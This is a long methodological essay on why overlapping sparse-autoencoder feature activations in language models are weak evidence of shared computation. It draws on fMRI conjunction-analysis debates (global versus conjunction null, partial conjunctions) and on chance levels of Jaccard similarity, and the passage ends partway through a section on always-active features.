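# What overlapping feature activations can and cannot show about shared computation in language models

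## Features, overlap and the inference to shared computation

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output, often find the same internal unit active while a language model does two different things, such as completing a sentence in English and completing its French translation. They conclude that the model processes both in the same way. Neuroscientists have argued for decades over a similar conclusion from brain scans, where music and speech, for example, activate some of the same regions. The conclusion is sometimes correct, but overlap alone does not establish it, because a unit can be active in two tasks for reasons unrelated to shared processing.

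### Activations, layers and features

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. In between, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called activations, which it revises in a series of steps, or layers. Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that interpretability researchers often use, has 26 layers and keeps 2,304 numbers per token. As Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, activations carry rich information about the model's computations, but they are opaque to human readers in raw form.

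Almost all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual picture of how their layers pass information to one another. Each token has a list of numbers, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this stream and adds the result of its computation back in. The stream itself does no processing, so at any depth it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Inside a layer, attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's stream separately. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, the scores from which it computes the probabilities of the next token.

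An MLP consists of neurons, each outputting a single number. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated inputs, which makes it hard to interpret a network neuron by neuron. Anthropic (2023) gives the standard example of a neuron in the vision network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. Researchers therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a direction or learned unit in the model's activations that responds to a describable property of the input, such as "text in French" or "name of a city".

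The common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list z, with one entry for each feature in its dictionary and nearly all entries at zero. Its decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Here dⱼ is feature j's fixed direction, zⱼ is the feature's strength on the current token, and b is a constant. Training pushes the SAE to rebuild x accurately while using few features. A feature is active on a token when zⱼ is above zero, so the SAE replaces 2,304 unreadable numbers with a short list of active features. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) applies dictionaries of about 65,000 features to Gemma-2-2B's residual stream after layer 12. The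 features come without names, so a person or another language model looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label.

Ablation is one of two kinds of experiment that intervene on the model instead of only observing it. The researcher removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with a neutral value, and observes what changes. For an SAE feature, this means setting zⱼ to zero, decoding, and running the rest of the model on the altered vector. Because an SAE never reconstructs the vector perfectly, Hoang and colleagues measure a feature's effect on the logits against the intact reconstruction, not the original activation. Otherwise, the reconstruction error would count as an effect of the feature. The immediate change is always −zⱼdⱼ, which lies along one fixed line, but the later layers transform it, and the effect on the output can differ from one text to the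 next.

In patching, the researcher replaces a component's activation with its value from another run of the model. One could run a model on a sentence about which country Tokyo is in, copy the relevant activations into a run on the same sentence about Paris, and check whether the model now answers "Japan". The RAVEL benchmark, which Hoang and colleagues use, also requires that the model's other facts about Paris, such as its language and continent, stay the same.

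In 2026, several groups argued again for using neurons as the unit of analysis. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, showed that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that Inception v1 looks tangled because of flaws in its architecture, and that weak tools made it look worse. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, describe language-model neurons as sparse, predictable and concisely describable. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. The choice of unit affects which overlaps a researcher will find, but the inference from overlap to shared computation has the same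 logic for neurons as for SAE features.

### The comparison with brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by a few seconds. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, boxes typically two or three millimetres on a side, and records one signal for each. A voxel holds hundreds of thousands of neurons or more. The raw signal is hard to interpret by itself, so experimenters compare the signal during a task with the signal during a control condition that differs, ideally, only in the process of interest. This comparison, called a contrast, is made at every voxel and gives a map of where the task raised the signal above the control. The maps from two tasks may overlap.

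Neuroscience and interpretability research both infer function from maps of activity. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) argue in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* that the two fields share goals, concepts and methods, and differ mainly in their material, since brains are hard to access and researchers can inspect artificial networks directly. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) uses SAE features to predict the responses of individual voxels in eight people. The analysis selected 828 different features at least once for voxels in the brain's language network. The analogy between voxels and features is limited because a voxel pools a huge number of cells only by location, whereas training shapes an SAE feature to respond to something in particular. Interpretability researchers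 can also record every unit without scanner noise and ablate any of them, so they have less reason to rely on activity maps alone.

### The argument from overlap

Written out, the inference is short:

1. Feature F is active when the model performs task A.
2. Feature F is active when the model performs task B.
3. Therefore A and B share a computation.

Some brain imaging studies make the same inference from overlapping voxels or regions instead of features. The 2014 fMRI study *Neural Substrates of Interactive Musical Improvisation*, which scanned jazz musicians as they improvised in exchange with a partner, takes the overlap between music and language as support for the view that the two rely in part on a common network of prefrontal and temporal areas. It suggests that this network may serve auditory communication in general. Kunert and Slevc (2015), in *A Commentary on: "Neural overlap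 in processing music and speech"*, explain why common regions are insufficient evidence for shared circuitry. One region may contain separate but intermingled populations of neurons for music and for language, which the scanner cannot distinguish. Different mental processes may also activate the same site. For instance, listening to music over the noise of the scanner may require more focused attention than listening to speech, and prefrontal activity could reflect that effort.

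In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) make a careful version of this argument. They took paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They then computed the Jaccard similarity between versions, which is the number of features active in both divided by the number active in either. They reason that if the same features are active on translations but not on unrelated texts, the model must represent a text in a common format, whatever its language. Overlap between translations was higher in the middle layers than at the beginning and end of the model. The comparison with unrelated paragraphs makes this much stronger than the three-step argument, because it accounts for features that are active on almost any text. Their conclusion is also narrower than step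 3, since it concerns how the model represents a text, not what it computes from it.

Overlap is easy to confuse with co-activation. Overlap means that the same SAE feature is active (above zero) on inputs from both task A and task B, while co-activation means that two different features are active on the same input. For example, a feature for plus signs and a feature for two-digit numbers may co-activate on the prompt "17 + 25 =". If the feature for two-digit numbers is also active on a list of bus routes, arithmetic and bus routes overlap in that feature. Neither co-activation nor overlap implies the other. Two features could be active together on every sum in a dataset and never on anything else, so that they always co-activate but contribute no overlap between sums and other tasks.

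### Four meanings of "shared"

The trouble with step 3 is the word "share", which can express at least four claims:

- The same unit is active in both tasks.
- The same information is present in both tasks.
- Both outputs depend on the unit.
- The unit performs the same operation in both tasks.

Steps 1 and 2 establish only that the same unit is active, and only if the researcher tests them against the right null hypothesis. The set of active features can differ sharply from the set that matters to the answer. Lindsey and colleagues asked Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three pruned graphs, which keep the features with a significant influence on the answer. So about half of the features active in every language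 were pruned from at least one graph.

A claim about information needs a reason to think that the unit's activity means the same thing in both tasks. Researchers usually rely on the feature's label for this. Neuroscientists call reasoning from the label to a process "reverse inference". Information can also be present without being used. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give an example from human vision in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorize the object. Similarly, according to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), even an accurate description of the texts that activate an SAE feature cannot specify how suppressing the feature would change the model's computation.

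Testing whether both tasks depend on a feature therefore requires intervening on it in each. A large effect of ablation in both is good evidence that they do. A small effect is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate. Hu and colleagues report that when attention heads are ablated, later components partly compensate, to a degree that varies with the input. Their biological parallel suggests that a large effect can also mislead. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one song region disrupts singing at once, while permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit, apparently because sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream.

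Psychologists cannot ablate parts of a healthy brain, so they test for shared resources by checking whether one task interferes with another. Kunert and Slevc describe an experiment in which people read sentences such as "the attorney advised the defendant was likely to commit more crimes", where "defendant" at first looks like the object of "advised". Readers slow down at "was". They slowed down more when they heard a harmonically unexpected chord at that word, but a chord played on an unexpected instrument had no such effect. Kunert and Slevc regard results of this kind as compelling evidence that music and language draw on shared resources. These results don't establish what the shared resource does, and researchers still disagree over whether it processes structure, directs attention or exercises cognitive control.

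To show that a feature performs the same operation in two tasks, a researcher has to specify that operation and derive predictions that rival accounts do not make. *PULSE* (2026), which uses SAE features to estimate how useful an example in a prompt will be to a model, gives some reason for caution about inferring a shared operation from shared activation. Of the features active in exactly two of its four datasets, 44.1% counted in favour of an example in one dataset and against it in the other. Signs were also mixed for 60.9% of the features active in exactly three datasets and 75.0% of those active in all four. Assigning signs by coin toss would give 50%, 75% and 87.5%, so the shared features kept their sign only somewhat more often than chance. The scoring method assigns these signs, so they cannot prove that the model's own operation differs between datasets. They do show that a feature's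 activity in two tasks is weak evidence of how it relates to success in each.

Most researchers who cite overlapping activations as evidence of shared computation want to show that the same component performs the same operation in both tasks and that both outputs depend on it.

### Three test cases

Suppose that a model has a feature labeled "the answer is a number", which is active at the end of both "17 + 25 =" and "The French Revolution began in the year". In both cases the same unit is active and the same information is present, that a numeral comes next. Ablating the feature might well make the model less likely to output a numeral in either case, and raising the scores of numerals might be all that the feature does in both. All four claims could then be true of this feature. It would still be a mistake to conclude that the model works out sums and recalls dates by the same computation,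 because the two tasks share only a last step that fixes the format of the answer. Shone and Dunlap describe a similar real case, a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both when the prompt concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel, two facts that have little in common except the name.

A feature with almost the same pattern of activity can play a far more substantial role in a computation. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku that is active when the model adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. It was also active in academic citations, just before the year of publication. One of these cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose volumes are counted from 1959, so the year was 36 + 1959 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two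 numbers that end in 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, which ends in 8, as 9 + 9 does. Because the replacement changed the answer in the way that addition predicts, it showed that sums and dates shared an addition step here. A list of active features would not have distinguished this case from the invented one.

The second test case is copying. Given "violin lamp river … violin lamp", a model continues with "river", and given "Marta lives in Oslo. … Marta lives in", it continues with "Oslo". One component could support both answers by finding the earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copying whatever came next. Both answers would then depend on the same component performing the same operation, but it would carry different information, "river" in one prompt and "Oslo" in the other. A researcher who compared only the features that represent content would find no overlap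 and could miss the shared computation.

Hoang and colleagues call a feature value-like if it stands for fixed information, such as a fact about Paris, and pointer-like if it supports an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. For each of several tasks, they identified the features that were active on at least 90% of the examples. In one type of SAE, they found five such features for a copying task and nine for a task of matching trigger words to labels. The two sets had four features in common out of ten in total, a Jaccard similarity of 0.40. Ablating all nine features of the matching task together cut its accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while ablating nine other features of similar frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average. Ablating the five features of the copying task reduced its accuracy to 65.1%, against 95.7% for the controls. Each task therefore depends on its own set. But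 because the ablations removed whole sets, they do not show that the four common features caused the loss in either task, let alone that those four do the same thing in both.

For the last case, imagine a model that can pick the larger of two prices, whether they appear in digits ("$40 or $65") or in words ("forty dollars or sixty-five dollars"). One group of neurons in layer 8 compares the digits, and a separate group in layer 12 compares the words. Both groups compute the same function, and the same information, which price is larger, is present in both tasks. But no unit in either group is active in both tasks, and ablating the first group would impair the comparison of digits and leave the comparison of words intact. The model therefore has two mechanisms of the same kind rather than one shared mechanism, and a researcher who repaired a fault in the first would leave any fault in the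 second untouched. The two groups might also use different methods. One might subtract while the other compares digit by digit, and Vilas and colleagues note that different algorithms can realize a single capacity.

Two such groups in a brain could lie within one voxel and look like a single active site. A transformer's residual stream can also make two groups look like one, even when the measurement isn't blurred. Both groups might add their result to the stream in the same direction, such as one for "the second price is larger". An SAE trained on a later layer would then find one feature active in both tasks, and ablating it would impair both answers, even though two separate mechanisms had made the comparison.

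## Testing for a conjunction: the minimum statistic and its null hypotheses

The argument from overlap starts from two premises, that a feature is active in task A and that it is active in task B. Recordings cover only a sample of prompts, but the premises are meant to hold for untried prompts too, and they require the feature to respond more to the task than to other text. Each premise therefore needs a statistical test. Testing whether both are true raises a further problem, which neuroscientists argued over for years. The dispute grew out of a 1997 experimental design and peaked in 2005, when the journal *NeuroImage* published an objection to the usual test and a reply in the same issue.

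### Cognitive conjunction

Cognitive subtraction is neuroscientists' standard contrast between a task and its control condition, or baseline. To study phonological retrieval (finding the spoken form of a word), they could scan people naming pictures and subtract the signal recorded while the same people view pictures in silence.

Suitable baselines are hard to find, as Price, Moore and Friston (1997) point out in *Subtractions, conjunctions, and interactions in experimental design of activation studies*. People who look at a picture of a dog may well think the word "dog", and then the baseline contains the process it should leave out. Subtraction also depends on "pure insertion", the assumption that adding a process to a task leaves the other processes unchanged. If people look at a picture more closely when they have to name it, visual areas will show up in the comparison even though those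 areas don't retrieve words.

Price and Friston (1997), in *Cognitive conjunction*, proposed a design that avoids both problems. It uses two or more pairs of tasks. The tasks in a pair may differ in several ways, but the process of interest must be the only difference common to all the pairs. The experimenters then look for regions active in every comparison. In their study of phonological retrieval, people named words, objects, letters or colors, and four regions were active whichever they named: the left frontal operculum, the left thalamus, the rear underside of the left temporal lobe, and the midline of the cerebellum. A region that responded only because people looked harder at objects would presumably not have been active in the comparison for letters.

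A conjunction design gives experimenters much more freedom in choosing a baseline, and interpretability researchers use similar logic when they look for features common to several languages. But the design works only if the brain region really is active in every comparison. If a region responded when people named objects and colors but not when they named words or letters, the response could still come from looking more closely rather than from naming.

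### The minimum statistic and the global null

*Multisubject fMRI Studies and Conjunction Analyses* (Friston, Holmes and colleagues, 1999) introduced a test that uses the minimum statistic, the smallest of the test statistics from the comparisons at one voxel. If the minimum is high, all the other statistics are at least as high.

How high it has to be depends on the null hypothesis. Friston and his coauthors used the global null, the hypothesis that there is no effect in any of the comparisons. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no effect, so a single test has a p-value of t or less by chance with probability t. For n independent tests without any effect, the probability that all n have p-values of t or less is tⁿ. Keeping this at 5% requires

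tⁿ = 0.05, so t = 0.05^(1/n)

With two tests, each p-value can therefore be as high as 0.05^(1/2), or about 0.224. With three, the threshold is 0.05^(1/3), or about 0.368. With five, it is about 0.549, so a test can pass even if its result points slightly in the wrong direction.

This test was attractive because it was sensitive in small studies. Researchers normally use a random-effects analysis, which accounts for how much people differ, to generalize from the people scanned to a population. A technical report from FMRIB, Oxford University's brain imaging center, explains that this is usually difficult with small samples because the analysis overestimates the variance. A fixed-effects analysis ignores the differences between people and is more sensitive, but its conclusions hold only for the people scanned. Friston and his coauthors therefore treated each person as a separate test and looked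 for a conjunction across people. They claimed that researchers could then conclude that every person in the study showed the effect and that at least a certain proportion of the population would show it.

To draw a conclusion about a proportion, let γ be the fraction of the population with the effect. People with the effect pass a test at level t with probability at most 1, and people without it pass with probability t. The probability that n randomly chosen people all pass is therefore at most (γ + (1 − γ)t)ⁿ. If six people all pass at t = 0.05, any γ below about 0.59 would make this less than 5% likely, so the researcher can conclude that at least about 59% of the population has the effect. The global null can be rejected if all six p-values are 0.607 or lower, but at that looser threshold the calculation supports only the conclusion that γ is above zero.

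### The conjunction null

In *Valid Conjunction Inference with the Minimum Statistic*, Nichols, Brett and colleagues (2005) objected that this test has the wrong null hypothesis for a claim that every task has an effect. Rejecting the hypothesis that no task has an effect shows only that at least one does. To conclude that all of them do, a researcher has to reject the conjunction null, the hypothesis that at least one task has no effect.

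The conjunction null includes the case in which neither task has an effect and the case in which task A has a strong effect and task B has none. In the second case, task A almost always passes the global-null test's threshold of p < 0.224, so the result depends on task B, which passes by chance 22.4% of the time. The test therefore falsely declares a conjunction about 22% of the time, although its nominal error rate is 5%.

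Nichols and his coauthors surveyed recent imaging papers and found that researchers very often misread a significant result as evidence of a logical "and". The mistake was easy to make because SPM, a widely used analysis package, offered the test as its conjunction method.

Their correction keeps the minimum statistic and changes the threshold. The smallest statistic has to pass the ordinary threshold for a single test, which means that every comparison has to be significant by itself. The p-value for the conjunction is the largest of the individual p-values:

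p(conjunction) = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

A researcher can threshold each map as usual and keep the voxels that pass the threshold in all of them. The table compares how often the two tests produce a false conjunction when the comparisons are independent.

| What is true | Test against the global null | Test against the conjunction null |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, no effect in either | 5% | 0.25% |
| Two tasks, strong effect in one | 22.4% | 5% |
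| Three tasks, no effect in any | 5% | 0.0125% |
| Three tasks, strong effect in one | 13.6% | 0.25% |
| Three tasks, strong effects in two | 36.8% | 5% |

The 5% limit on false conjunctions holds even if the comparisons are not independent. Suppose the conjunction null is true because task B has no effect. A false conjunction occurs only if A and B both have p-values of 0.05 or less. B has such a p-value at most 5% of the time, so both do at most 5% of the time, however the two results are related. The same argument applies if A is the task without an effect.

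Researchers often compare both tasks with the same baseline, C. If the signal during C happens to be low, A − C and B − C will both be high. With equal noise in the three conditions, the two comparisons have a correlation of 0.5. When there is no effect anywhere, the probability that both reach p = 0.224 then rises from 5% to about 10%, so the test does not control the false positive rate even for the global null. The largest p-value remains valid despite this correlation.

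However, the test is conservative when both effects are absent. Two independent tests then both reach 0.05 with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, so the actual error rate is one in 400 rather than one in 20. More generally, the error rate is exact when only one effect is missing, and the test becomes more conservative as more are missing (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2016, *Non‐parametric combination and related permutation tests for neuroimaging*). A researcher cannot correct for this by loosening the threshold without knowing how many effects are missing, which the test is meant to help determine.

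Nichols and his coauthors released modified code for SPM that tests the conjunction null by default. Other packages offer the same test. Thirion (2012) uses it in *tmin_statistic.py*, a worked example for the Python library nipy, to find regions active during both left and right finger tapping. *Shaping the physical world to our ends*, an fMRI study of technical reasoning, takes the largest p-value over four comparisons and infers an effect in all four where that value is significant. Three of the comparisons come from the same participants.

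The older rule also remained in use. In *Functionally aberrant electrophysiological cortical connectivities in first episode medication-naive schizophrenics* (2014), Lehmann, Faber and colleagues compared electrical brain activity in patients and healthy people in Bern, Osaka and Berlin. They cite both the 1999 test and the 2005 correction but apply the cube-root rule, under which three tests need p-values of only 0.368 each for a conjunction at the 0.05 level. They report six connections between brain regions as abnormal in all three groups, at a conjunction p-value below 0.001, which under this rule requires only p < 0.1 in each group. One of the six had an average strength of 0.384 (standard deviation 0.293) in the 36 healthy people in Bern and 0.277 (standard deviation 0.196) in the nine patients there. A t-test on these figures gives a one-tailed p-value of about 0.10. This is weak evidence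 that the connection was abnormal in the Bern patients, although the three groups together provide some evidence that it was abnormal in at least one.

### Effects in at least some of the tasks

Friston, Penny and Glaser (2005), in *Conjunction revisited*, agreed that the earlier test does not control false positives for the claim that all the effects are present, and that using the largest p-value does. They objected that the corrected test is very conservative, particularly when researchers test many voxels, and that researchers generally do not need to show that every effect is present.

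"Conjunction revisited" frames the question in terms of k, the number of comparisons out of n that have an effect. The researcher chooses a number u and tests whether k is greater than u. If k is at most u, at least n − u comparisons have no effect. When the tests are independent, the probability that all of those comparisons have p-values of t or less is at most tⁿ⁻ᵘ. The p-value for "more than u effects" is therefore the largest individual p-value raised to the power n − u. Setting u = 0 gives the 1999 test, and setting u = n − 1 gives the test against the conjunction null.

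The right choice of u depends on the purpose of the comparisons. Friston, Penny and Glaser call comparisons "congruent" if they test for the same treatment, and consider it enough to show an effect in at least one of them. This is reasonable if, for instance, the same person does the same task in several sessions and nobody doubts that the sessions are alike. Cognitive conjunctions use different tasks, so their comparisons are "incongruent", and some may share an uninteresting effect. If u of them share it, showing more than u effects is sufficient, because the uninteresting effect cannot account for all of them. In the naming study, suppose the comparisons for objects and colors both involve closer looking. Effects in at least three of the four comparisons would have to include one for words or letters, which closer looking does not explain. With u = 2, the threshold for each test would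 be 0.05^(1/2), or 0.224, instead of 0.05.

This works well for a researcher who has many comparisons and wants to exclude a known alternative explanation. It doesn't help with only two tasks, because more than one effect out of two means both, and the p-value is again the larger of the two. It also doesn't show which comparisons have the effect. Claims about overlap in language models often concern two named tasks or languages, and the correction by Nichols and his coauthors still applies to those claims.

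In 2008, Benjamini and Heller generalized the problem further with a test for the partial conjunction null, the hypothesis that fewer than r of n effects are real. Wang and Owen (2015), in *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, describe the method as ignoring the r − 1 smallest p-values and applying an ordinary meta-analysis to the rest. Under the null, at most r − 1 effects are real, so in the worst case the omitted p-values can account for all of them, and the meta-analysis tests whether any other effect is real.

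Suppose four tasks have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.01 and 0.40. To test for at least three effects, a researcher drops the two smallest, which leaves 0.01 and 0.40. The simplest way to combine these, the Bonferroni method, multiplies the smaller one by the number remaining. This gives 0.02, which is good evidence for at least three effects. To test for all four, the researcher drops the three smallest, leaving only 0.40, so there is no evidence for a conjunction of all four. When testing for at least three effects, the formula of Friston, Penny and Glaser uses only the largest p-value and gives 0.40² = 0.16. A single weak task can therefore keep their test from detecting three strong effects that the partial conjunction test would detect.

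Wang and Owen note that repeating the test for different values of r also yields a confidence interval for the number of real effects. In language processing, *Replicability Analysis for Natural Language Processing* (2017) applies partial conjunctions to comparisons of algorithms, where rejecting the global null shows only that one algorithm beats another on at least one dataset. Testing for an advantage on at least u of the N datasets supports a broader claim without requiring success on all of them. Results on several tasks may depend on one another, for example if a researcher uses the same control prompts for every task. *Testing partial conjunction hypotheses under dependency, with applications to meta-analysis* (Bogomolov, 2021) extends the theory to dependent tests.

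Simulations in *A covariate-adaptive test for replicability across multiple studies* (2025) support the concern about sensitivity. The simulations measured how often these tests detect real effects (their power) as the number of hypotheses rose from one to 250. When a test required effects in all four studies, its power fell rapidly towards zero under a standard correction for multiple testing. Power stayed fairly stable when the requirement was less demanding. A researcher with four tasks can therefore gain a lot of power by testing for effects in at least three, as long as they don't then claim effects in all four.

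### A dictionary of one million features

If an SAE's dictionary contains a million features and the prompts are long, many features will have a strength above zero somewhere in both tasks, including some that are active in almost any text. "Active in both tasks" therefore has to mean more active in each task than in a suitable control for that task. For sums such as "17 + 25 =", the control prompts could be lists with the same numbers and symbols but nothing to add. For recalling dates, they could be sentences about the same events that do not require a year. The conjunction null for a feature is then that, in at least one of the two tasks, it responds no more to the task prompts than to the control prompts.

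Even without scanner noise, a feature can appear to respond to a task by chance because of which prompts were chosen. Suppose a feature is active on three of 200 prompts for task B and on none of 200 control prompts. If the task makes no difference, the probability that all three active prompts fall in the task group is (200/400) × (199/399) × (198/398), or about 0.124. This is below the threshold of 0.224, so the feature could count towards a conjunction against the global null, but it is above the threshold of 0.05 that the conjunction null requires.

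Errors add up when many features are tested. In a hypothetical set of one million features, 10,000 respond only to task A, 1,000 respond to both tasks and the remaining 989,000 respond to neither. The table shows how many features would pass in both tasks without a correction for the number tested, assuming that the tests are independent and detect every real effect.

| Features that respond to | Number | Pass against the global null | Pass against the conjunction null |
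|---|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 989,000 | about 49,450 | about 2,470 |
| Task A only | 10,000 | about 2,240 | about 500 |
| Both tasks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

About 98% of the conjunctions in the global-null column are false. With the correct null hypothesis, about 75% are still false. These include 500 features that respond only to task A, which pass because task B reaches 0.05 by chance in one case in 20. Another 2,470 features respond to neither task and pass because both tasks reach 0.05 by chance in one case in 400. There are so many false conjunctions because the researcher tested a million features but controlled the error rate only for each one separately.

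The simplest remedy is to divide 0.05 by the number of features and require a p-value of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ in each task. The probability of any false conjunction in the whole dictionary is then at most 5%. The stricter threshold makes real conjunctions much harder to detect. With 200 task prompts and 200 controls, a feature that is never active on the controls must be active on at least five task prompts to pass at 0.05, and on at least 24 to pass at 5 × 10⁻⁸.

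Geneticists face almost the same problem when they test a million positions in the genome for an association with a trait and then try to replicate the promising ones. They often use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. *Discovering findings that replicate from a primary study of high dimension* (2012) explains why applying it to the larger of each position's two p-values can be too strict. In its example, one genetic variant has a p-value of 0.025/10⁶ in the original study and 0.025/200, or 0.000125, in a follow-up of 200 variants. Accepting this variant at a 5% false discovery rate among a million hypotheses would require at least 2,500 variants with p-values of 0.000125 or less in both studies, but the follow-up included only 200. The paper's alternative methods count the variant as replicated because they account for the original study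 having already reduced the candidates to 200.

An interpretability researcher could similarly test all the features in task A at 0.025/10⁶, which might leave 11,000. The researcher would then test only those in task B, at 0.025/11,000, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶. Features without an effect in A would add at most 2.5 percentage points to the probability of a false conjunction, and features without an effect in B would add at most another 2.5. The threshold in B is about 45 times looser than 5 × 10⁻⁸, so 19 active prompts would be enough instead of 24. Unlike the basic rule of taking the largest p-value, this procedure needs independent data for the two tasks. If both used the same control prompts, selection in A would favor features that happened to activate little on those controls, which would make them look more responsive in B too.

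Running more prompts also increases power and costs far less than scanning more people, but it makes trivial differences statistically significant. With 200,000 prompts in each condition, a feature that is active on 1.0% of task prompts and 0.8% of controls would pass even the strictest of these thresholds. The size of the effect in each task therefore matters as well as its p-value. Whether any one feature passes is a separate question from how many features two tasks would share by chance and how that chance overlap affects the Jaccard similarity.

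### Averaging over tasks

Instead of testing each task separately, researchers sometimes average a feature's activation over tasks and test that average. This is a worse version of the mistake of testing the global null. A feature with an average activation of 2 in task A and 0 in task B has the same overall average as one with an average activation of 1 in both.

The same happens with test statistics. Let z be the number of standard errors by which activation in a task exceeds activation in its control. A common way to combine two independent results is (z₁ + z₂)/√2, which is significant at the one-tailed 0.05 level if it exceeds about 1.64. If z is 5 in task A and 0 in task B, the combined value is 3.5, which is highly significant. It would still be 2.8 if z were −1 in B, where the feature would be less active than in the control. The minimum statistic at least requires a p-value no higher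 than 0.224 in task B. If the effect in A is strong enough, the combined value is significant even when B has no effect, so it leads to a false conjunction almost every time.

Imaging software still offers averages labeled as conjunctions. The toolbox described in *Image-Based Meta- and Mega-Analysis (IBMMA)* includes a test against the conjunction null, but also a "lenient" conjunction that averages test statistics even if some are not significant. This average can help find a weak but consistent effect, but it cannot show that the effect is present in every task.

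Some researchers also require that the two tasks not differ significantly. The memory-training study *Locating neural transfer effects of n-back training on the central executive* reports using the conjunction null to compare a memory task with an addition task, but describes the method as keeping voxels with main effects and no interaction, meaning no difference between the conditions. These criteria differ because the conjunction null requires an effect in each task but does not require the effects to be equally large. Suppose that z is 2.5 in task A and 0.8 in task B. The average effect is significant (combined z = 2.3) and the difference is not (z = 1.2), so the voxel passes under the study's description, even though the effect in B is not significant (p = 0.21) and there is therefore no conjunction. If z were 7 and 3, both effects would be clear, but the voxel would be excluded because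 the difference would also be significant.

### From common effects to common causes

A valid conjunction shows that one unit has both effects. To infer a common process from common activation, Price and Friston also had to assume that the process of interest was the only difference all their task pairs shared. A p-value does not test this assumption. If naming words, objects, letters and colors all required more attention than their baselines, a region involved in attention would show an effect in every comparison, and no correction for multiple testing would remove it.

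The same problem arises with features. Suppose a researcher compares arithmetic prompts with lists of numbers, and translation prompts with plain sentences. If the prompts for both tasks end in a question mark and none of the controls do, a feature that responds to question marks will pass a valid test for a conjunction. Taking the largest p-value would be equally valid for testing whether ablating a feature affects both tasks, but a conjunction of activations gives no information about the effects of ablation.

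## How much overlap arises without shared processing

Conjunction tests deal with one feature at a time. Many researchers instead compare the full sets of features active in each of two tasks, usually by reporting their Jaccard similarity. This score runs from 0 to 1 but has no fixed chance level. Two tasks that a model processes in entirely different ways might score 0.005 with one dictionary and 0.9 with another.

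### The chance level

Jaccard similarity (J) is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one. To find the score that chance would produce, suppose that each of N features belongs to set A with probability p and to set B with probability q, and that the two are independent. On average, Npq features belong to both sets. Adding Np and Nq counts these twice, so N(p + q − pq) features belong to at least one set. Dividing the first number by the second gives

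J(chance) = pq / (p + q − pq)

Here the average of the ratio equals the ratio of the two averages, though the two usually differ. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019) prove this in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* by considering only the features in at least one set. Each of these features is in both sets with probability pq/(p + q − pq), so that is also the expected share of them in both sets. Their subject was ecology, where the question is whether two species live on more of the same islands than chance would explain.

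If each set holds 1% of all features, the chance level is 0.005. In a dictionary of 10,000 features, two such sets would have 100 features each and share one on average, out of 199. The chance level rises steeply as the sets grow:

| Share of all features in each set | Chance level of J |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.82 |
| 95% | 0.90 |

Raw scores from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the sizes of the sets. In an example from *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity*, sets of 71 and 64 items out of 100 score about 0.5 by chance. Unequal sizes also limit the maximum score. A set of 100 features and a set of 1,000 cannot score above 0.1, even if the larger set contains all of the smaller one.

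The amount of overlap also depends on the model and the SAE. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, compared the features active on Serbian sentences in the Latin alphabet with those active on the same sentences in Cyrillic. Mean similarity was 0.73 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.48 in Llama-3.1-8B. The two models' SAEs differ in size and training, so this gap doesn't show that Gemma processes the two alphabets more similarly than Llama does.

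### Features that are active on almost everything

The formula assumes that all features are equally likely to be active, but in SAEs some features are active far more often than others. Suppose 100 of a dictionary's 10,000 features are active on every input, and each of the other 9,900 is active on 1% of inputs. Each input activates about 199 features. Two unrelated inputs share the 100 features that are always active and, on average, about one other. Together they activate about 297 different features, so J is about 101/297, or 0.34. If each input still activated about 199 features but all features were equally likely to be active, J would be about 0.01.

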